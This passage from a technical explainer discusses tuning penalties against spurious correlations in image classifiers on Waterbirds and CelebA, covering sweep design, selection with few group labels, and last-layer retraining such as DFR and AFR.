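The right-hand side is the covariance between the stronger feature and the label, and λ₂ does not affect it. In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.9, u = 0.2 and v = 1, the limit is 1.18. A network has no such formula because its features change during training, so collapse has to be detected from the training run.

One sign that the penalty is too large is a high classification loss, measured without the penalty term. A network that ignores the image can do no better than predict each class's share of the data, which gives a loss of 0.42 on CelebA and 0.54 on Waterbirds under ERM, and 0.69 with balanced classes. A training loss close to these values means that the penalty has outweighed the classification loss.

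Even with a much lower loss, a network can fail on the minority groups. On Waterbirds, a network that had learned only the background could reach a training loss of 0.17 while getting both minority groups wrong. Strong weight decay under ERM came close to this in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. A general penalty can therefore seriously harm minority accuracy even when it is far too weak to overwhelm the classification loss.

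In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) uses a sweep to show how adding a targeted penalty to group DRO can go wrong on Waterbirds. For each group, Mansouri measures the share of variation in the network's output that the background label does not explain. The penalty is large when this "information" is small in any group. The figures are means over five runs, with standard deviations for worst-group accuracy.

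| Penalty strength | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.2% | 85.4% | 0.26 |
| 0.00005 | 56.6% ± 5.8 | 79.7% | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 57.7% ± 8.3 | 79.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.0003 | 58.8% ± 8.7 | 69.9% | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 49.9% ± 1.8 | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| 0.003 | 48.6% ± 6.6 | 57.7% | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 22.7% ± 16.7 | 47.9% | 0.81 |

Worst-group accuracy rose slightly to a peak at a penalty strength of 0.0003, then fell far below its starting point. The rise may be due to chance, since the standard error at the peak is 3.9 points and the zero-penalty runs were the baseline for only one of the other settings. The fall at the highest strength is too large to be due to chance. These accuracies are all low for group DRO, probably because Mansouri trained a small network, MobileNetV3-small, for only ten passes through the data.

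The information measure kept rising while accuracy fell, so a falling penalty term does not show that accuracy is improving. All the images in a group share a background label, so the measure in effect rewards variation in the output within each group, which a network can also produce by classifying badly.

### Three goals that favour different penalties

"Only minority accuracy matters" could mean maximising accuracy on a named group, maximising worst-group accuracy, or maximising minority accuracy while keeping majority accuracy above some floor. The table uses SCER's error formula to show how much these goals differ. In the formula, accuracy is Φ(c + s) in the majority groups and Φ(c − s) in the minority groups. The core term c stays at 1.0, and only the spurious term s varies. The average assumes that the majority groups make up 95% of the data.

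| Spurious term | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Average | Best choice for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 31.9% | 99.3% | 96.0% | Average accuracy |
| 0.28 | 76.4% | 90.0% | 89.3% | Minority accuracy with a 90% majority floor |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | Worst-group accuracy |
| −0.3 | 90.3% | 75.8% | 76.5% | Minority accuracy with a 75% majority floor (approximately) |
| −1.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 52.4% | Minority accuracy with a 50% majority floor |

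At a spurious term s of −0.3, the minority error is 9.7% and the majority error is 24.2%. The model uses the feature in reverse, treating a water background as evidence for a landbird. Minority accuracy keeps rising as s becomes more negative, so someone who looked only at minority accuracy would never have a reason to stop lowering s. Worst-group accuracy peaks at s = 0, because below zero the majority groups have the lowest accuracy.

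Some methods can't make the spurious effect negative. A penalty on the size of the effect, such as γb² in the two-feature example or BiasFlow's squared distance between group means, is lowest when the effect is zero, so it doesn't push the effect below zero. The spurious term that Park and colleagues add to the loss in SCER is signed, so a negative value would lower the loss further. But SCER also includes the group DRO loss, which would rise as the majority groups became the worst-performing.

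Reweighting can more easily reverse the sign of the spurious feature's weight in the model. If minority examples make up 5% of the data, giving each one 19 times the weight of a majority example balances the groups. A weight of 35 makes the minority groups 65% of the weighted data and changes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label from 0.9 to −0.3. In the linear example with a noisy core feature (error variance 0.5), an unpenalised model trained on this weighted data gives the spurious feature a negative weight, about a sixth the size of the core feature's weight.

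If the only aim is accuracy in the two minority groups, and the class scores can be scaled separately for each background, the best scaling factors make the classifier answer "waterbird" for every land background and "landbird" for every water background. The classifier is then 100% accurate on the minority groups and 0% accurate on the majority groups. ElRep cannot single out gender in this way, but it can have the equivalent effect on a class by making the network answer "blond" too readily.

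A floor on majority accuracy rules out these solutions, but it may also rule out every penalty in the sweep. In another experiment, Mansouri required overall validation accuracy to be at most one point below ERM's, then picked the penalised model with the most information. In two of five runs, none of the three penalty strengths met the requirement. The selected models were also no less sensitive to the background. When Mansouri pasted waterbirds from water onto new backgrounds, accuracy was 52.9 points lower on land than on water, compared with 52.6 points for ERM. Including λ = 0 in the sweep ensures at least one candidate meets a floor set relative to the unpenalised model.

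### Running the sweep

A sweep that avoids most of these problems has five steps:

1. Name the group or groups that matter, and set the lowest acceptable accuracy for the others, before looking at any results.
2. Train at λ = 0 and then at strengths that rise by a factor of about three each time, until the network clearly collapses.
3. Plot the accuracy of every group against the logarithm of λ, along with the classification loss and the share of examples that receive each label.
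4. Choose λ using validation examples from the named groups, among the settings that meet the floor.
5. Measure the chosen model's accuracy once on fresh data that played no part in training or selection.

The logarithmic grid is useful because the right order of magnitude is often unknown, as Park and colleagues' results with ElRep suggest. With two strengths to tune, a full grid of seven values each would need 49 settings. Starting with λ₁ fixed at ten times λ₂, the ratio between Wen and colleagues' ranges, requires fewer runs, and the ratio can be varied later if the results justify it.

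The batch size should stay fixed during the sweep. ElRep computes its norms over a batch, so doubling the batch size roughly doubles the squared Frobenius norm and multiplies the nuclear norm by about 1.4. The classification loss is usually averaged over the batch, so it does not grow. The same λ₁ and λ₂ therefore act as stronger penalties in larger batches.

It is also safer to avoid the last good setting before a collapse. JTT's sudden failure in the BiasFlow sweep shows that the boundary can be sharp, and a small change in the data or training schedule could move it.

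### How well the data can rank penalties

If a network's true accuracy on blond men is 90%, the standard error on the 180 in CelebA's test set is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 180) = 0.022

or 2.2 points. An approximate 95% interval runs from 86% to 94%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 blond men.

Models trained with different values of λ and tested on the same faces are easier to compare than this suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. The comparison depends only on the faces that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are ten such faces among the blond men, and the first model is right on seven of them and the second on three. The first model's accuracy is 2.2 points higher, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time. Neighbouring values of λ will often give accuracies that differ by no more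 than 2.2 points.

Picking the highest score also makes the result look too good. If ten settings all had a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors, the highest score would average about 93.4%. Mistakes the settings share reduce this bias, but early stopping adds to it because every saved version of the network is another candidate. The last step of the sweep therefore needs fresh data.

The one-standard-error rule helps avoid reading too much into small differences by treating every setting within one standard error of the best score as a candidate. In ordinary regression, the strongest penalty among the candidates is then chosen because it gives the simplest model. When stronger penalties reduce majority-group accuracy, the weakest candidate is the better choice.

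In Mansouri's sweep, the best worst-group accuracy was 58.8%, with a standard error of 3.9 points over the five runs. Any setting above 54.9% is therefore a candidate, and the weakest penalty among these is 0.00005, at 56.6%. Compared with the best setting, its worst-group accuracy is 2.2 points lower, which may not be a real loss, and its average accuracy is 9.8 points higher. These are test results, so they can illustrate the rule but should not be used to choose the penalty.

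Accuracy also varies with the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the standard deviations in Mansouri's sweep reached 16.7 points. Training each setting with five random seeds and averaging the results cuts the standard error from this source by a factor of 2.2, but it does not make up for a small validation group. Someone who plans to use a single trained network should also look at the spread between seeds, because one run in five could fail even if the mean is high.

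### Selecting with few group labels

With very few minority examples, tuning may be little better than guessing. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two in each minority group. They conclude that having so few minority examples in the validation set makes model selection and tuning unreliable.

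With two validation images from the minority group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% on that group will tie with or beat one with a true accuracy of 90% about 45% of the time.

Overall loss is a more stable measure because it uses every example. In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) compared tuning on overall loss with tuning on worst-group loss, using simulations of methods that try to predict well in overlapping groups. They designed the data so that lowering overall loss could raise worst-group loss. With 26,000 training points, tuning on worst-group loss gave better worst-group results. With 260, it was unreliable, and for one method it gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning on overall loss. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning on the target measure when there is enough validation data, and say that overall loss is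 often more reliable when there is not.

That advice is risky for penalties on spurious features, because selecting by overall loss may consistently pick the wrong model. In a separate experiment on Waterbirds, Mansouri chose among five penalty strengths by average validation loss, without group labels. The chosen models' average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than with no penalty, but their worst-group accuracy was 12.6 points lower (95% interval 3.7 to 21.6). Mansouri designed this analysis after seeing earlier test results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned experiment.

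Adding group labels at the end of the process hardly helped. When Mansouri used them to choose only among settings whose average loss was within one standard error of the lowest, worst-group accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 43.1% without them and 55.7% with no penalty. The filter on average loss had probably already removed the better settings. A floor on average performance therefore needs to be loose enough to allow the trade-off the penalty is meant to make.

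Which of the two measures to use depends on how much minority accuracy varies across the sweep. Even 20 minority examples are enough to avoid the worst settings if it varies by 40 points, but 180 are too few to find the best setting if it varies by only three.

Other measures fall between these extremes. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a study of image datasets with many groups, found that tuning on the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group test accuracy than tuning on the single worst group. The average is less sensitive to chance in any one group. With only four groups, though, the three worst would include at least one group that the penalty is not meant to help.

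Group labels are probably most valuable in the validation set. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), one level of training fits the model while another adjusts the training settings to lower the worst-group validation loss. The method guesses which group each training example belongs to. Many guesses were wrong, but worst-group validation accuracy fell much less than the accuracy of the guesses.

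A small number of labels can also be enough if there is little to tune. Seo and Han tuned a single scaling factor for CelebA and got almost the same worst-group accuracy with 10% of the validation set as with all of it. A 10% sample would contain about 18 blond men.

### Selecting with no group labels

Worst-group accuracy can't be computed when the validation set has no group labels, so Yang and colleagues use worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on the two labels. This can detect a network that does poorly on the rare class, but it can miss poor accuracy on a group within that class. In CelebA's validation set, only 182 of the 3,056 images of blond people show men, so a ten-point gain for blond men raises accuracy on the class by 0.6 points.

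Worst-class accuracy can even fall when the model changes in the desired way. This table uses the simple model of hair and gender scores again and adds the accuracy on all blond faces, calculated using the proportions in the test set. In every row, this is the worst-class accuracy.

| Classifier | Blond men | Blond women | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| No reliance on gender | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
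| Lower threshold for "blond" | 58.1% | 92.1% | 89.8% |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy would mean choosing the lower threshold and rejecting the classifier that ignores gender, even though that classifier's worst-group accuracy is almost 24 points higher than ERM's.

On Waterbirds, worst-class accuracy works better because the standard validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds for each kind of bird. Balancing the set this way requires background labels. In a validation set drawn from the training data, only about 5% of waterbirds would have a land background, so worst-class accuracy would be a poor measure of accuracy on those birds.

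Mansouri recommends leaving the penalty at zero unless there is a group-labelled validation set or a separate requirement for the penalty to meet. This seems sensible for general penalties too, since they can harm the minority groups without visibly changing average accuracy. Labelling a few hundred validation examples, while deliberately searching for the rare groups, is likely to be a better use of time than a longer sweep.

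### Retraining the last layer instead

Changing a classifier by raising λ also takes a lot of compute, since a sweep over eight strengths with five seeds requires 40 training runs. Class-specific scaling takes a few seconds on a trained network. Retraining the last layer takes somewhat longer than scaling, but it can change the weight on each feature as well as the threshold.

The standard version is deep feature reweighting (DFR), one of the methods in the BiasFlow experiments. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes the original procedure, which splits the validation set in half. From one half, DFR keeps every example from the smallest group and samples the same number from each of the others. It fits the new last layer with an ℓ1 penalty, averages the results over ten such samples, and uses the other half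 to choose the penalty strength.

The table compares worst-group accuracies from several papers. Seo and Han used the smaller ResNet-18 on CelebA, and training details differ between papers, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with ElRep | Validation | 52.6% | 79.8% |
| ERM with one scaling factor per class | Validation | 82.8% | 81.6% |
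| ERM with a class-balanced last layer | None | 73.7% | 92.6% |
| ERM with a group-balanced last layer | Held-out data | 87.0% | 92.4% |
| Group DRO with ElRep | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.8% |

For a network trained with ERM, the two less demanding options, scaling and retraining the last layer, both beat ElRep by at least 20 points on CelebA. On Waterbirds, scaling is only slightly better than ElRep, but retraining the last layer is about 12 points better. ElRep is competitive when combined with group DRO, which requires group labels for the whole training set.

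The class-balanced result on Waterbirds makes class balancing look more effective than it is. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the layer on half of the validation set, in which each kind of bird already appears equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balanced the groups. On CelebA, where balancing the classes did not balance the groups, the class-balanced layer was 13 points worse than the group-balanced one.

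LaBonte and colleagues also trained a network on one part of the training data and retrained its last layer on the rest, balancing only the classes. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, with no extra labels, and they called it a "free lunch". The gain was puzzling because the two parts had the same imbalance between groups.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* attributes the benefit of retraining to better group balance in the held-out data. Retraining improved on ERM when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Class balancing often improves the balance between groups too. The researchers, who include two of the three from the earlier study, had first suspected that networks compress the features of their training examples so much that the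 last layer learns a biased boundary, which fresh examples then correct. They found little sign of such compression over the usual length of training.

Another method in that study, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), balances the groups without labelling them. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), divided by the size of its class, where p is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4 and classes of equal size, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Minority examples tend to have low values of p, so they get larger weights, but so do mislabelled examples. Choosing γ for worst-group accuracy again requires some group labels.

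Retraining, like tuning, is limited by the number of minority examples. Half of CelebA's validation set contains about 91 blond men, so a balanced sample has only 364 faces to train a layer with 2,048 inputs. The other half, used for selection, also has about 91 blond men, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points at 90% accuracy. Delzer and Bender point out that when the smallest group is tiny, the few examples in a balanced set may not represent their groups. With eight examples per group, as in their training sets, fitting one scaling factor would be safer than training a new layer. Retraining also cannot recover a core feature that the network never learned.

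A penalty can be combined with refitting the last layer, but it matters whether the penalty is chosen before or after refitting. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a network's features. Before they refitted the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 69.0% for one and 78.9% for the other. After refitting on group-balanced data, both reached about 90%. Anyone choosing between them before refitting would have relied on a ten-point advantage that made almost no difference to the final classifier's worst-group accuracy.

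Wang and colleagues therefore refit the last layer for every candidate before comparing them. They fit and rank the new layers on the same validation data, which favours candidates that happen to fit those examples well, so it would be better to reserve part of the data for ranking. The same approach can show whether a larger λ is worthwhile if every network in the sweep, including the one at λ = 0, gets a new last layer or scaling factor. If the penalised networks are then no better than the unpenalised one, the penalty adds nothing to what refitting or rescaling alone achieves with less compute.
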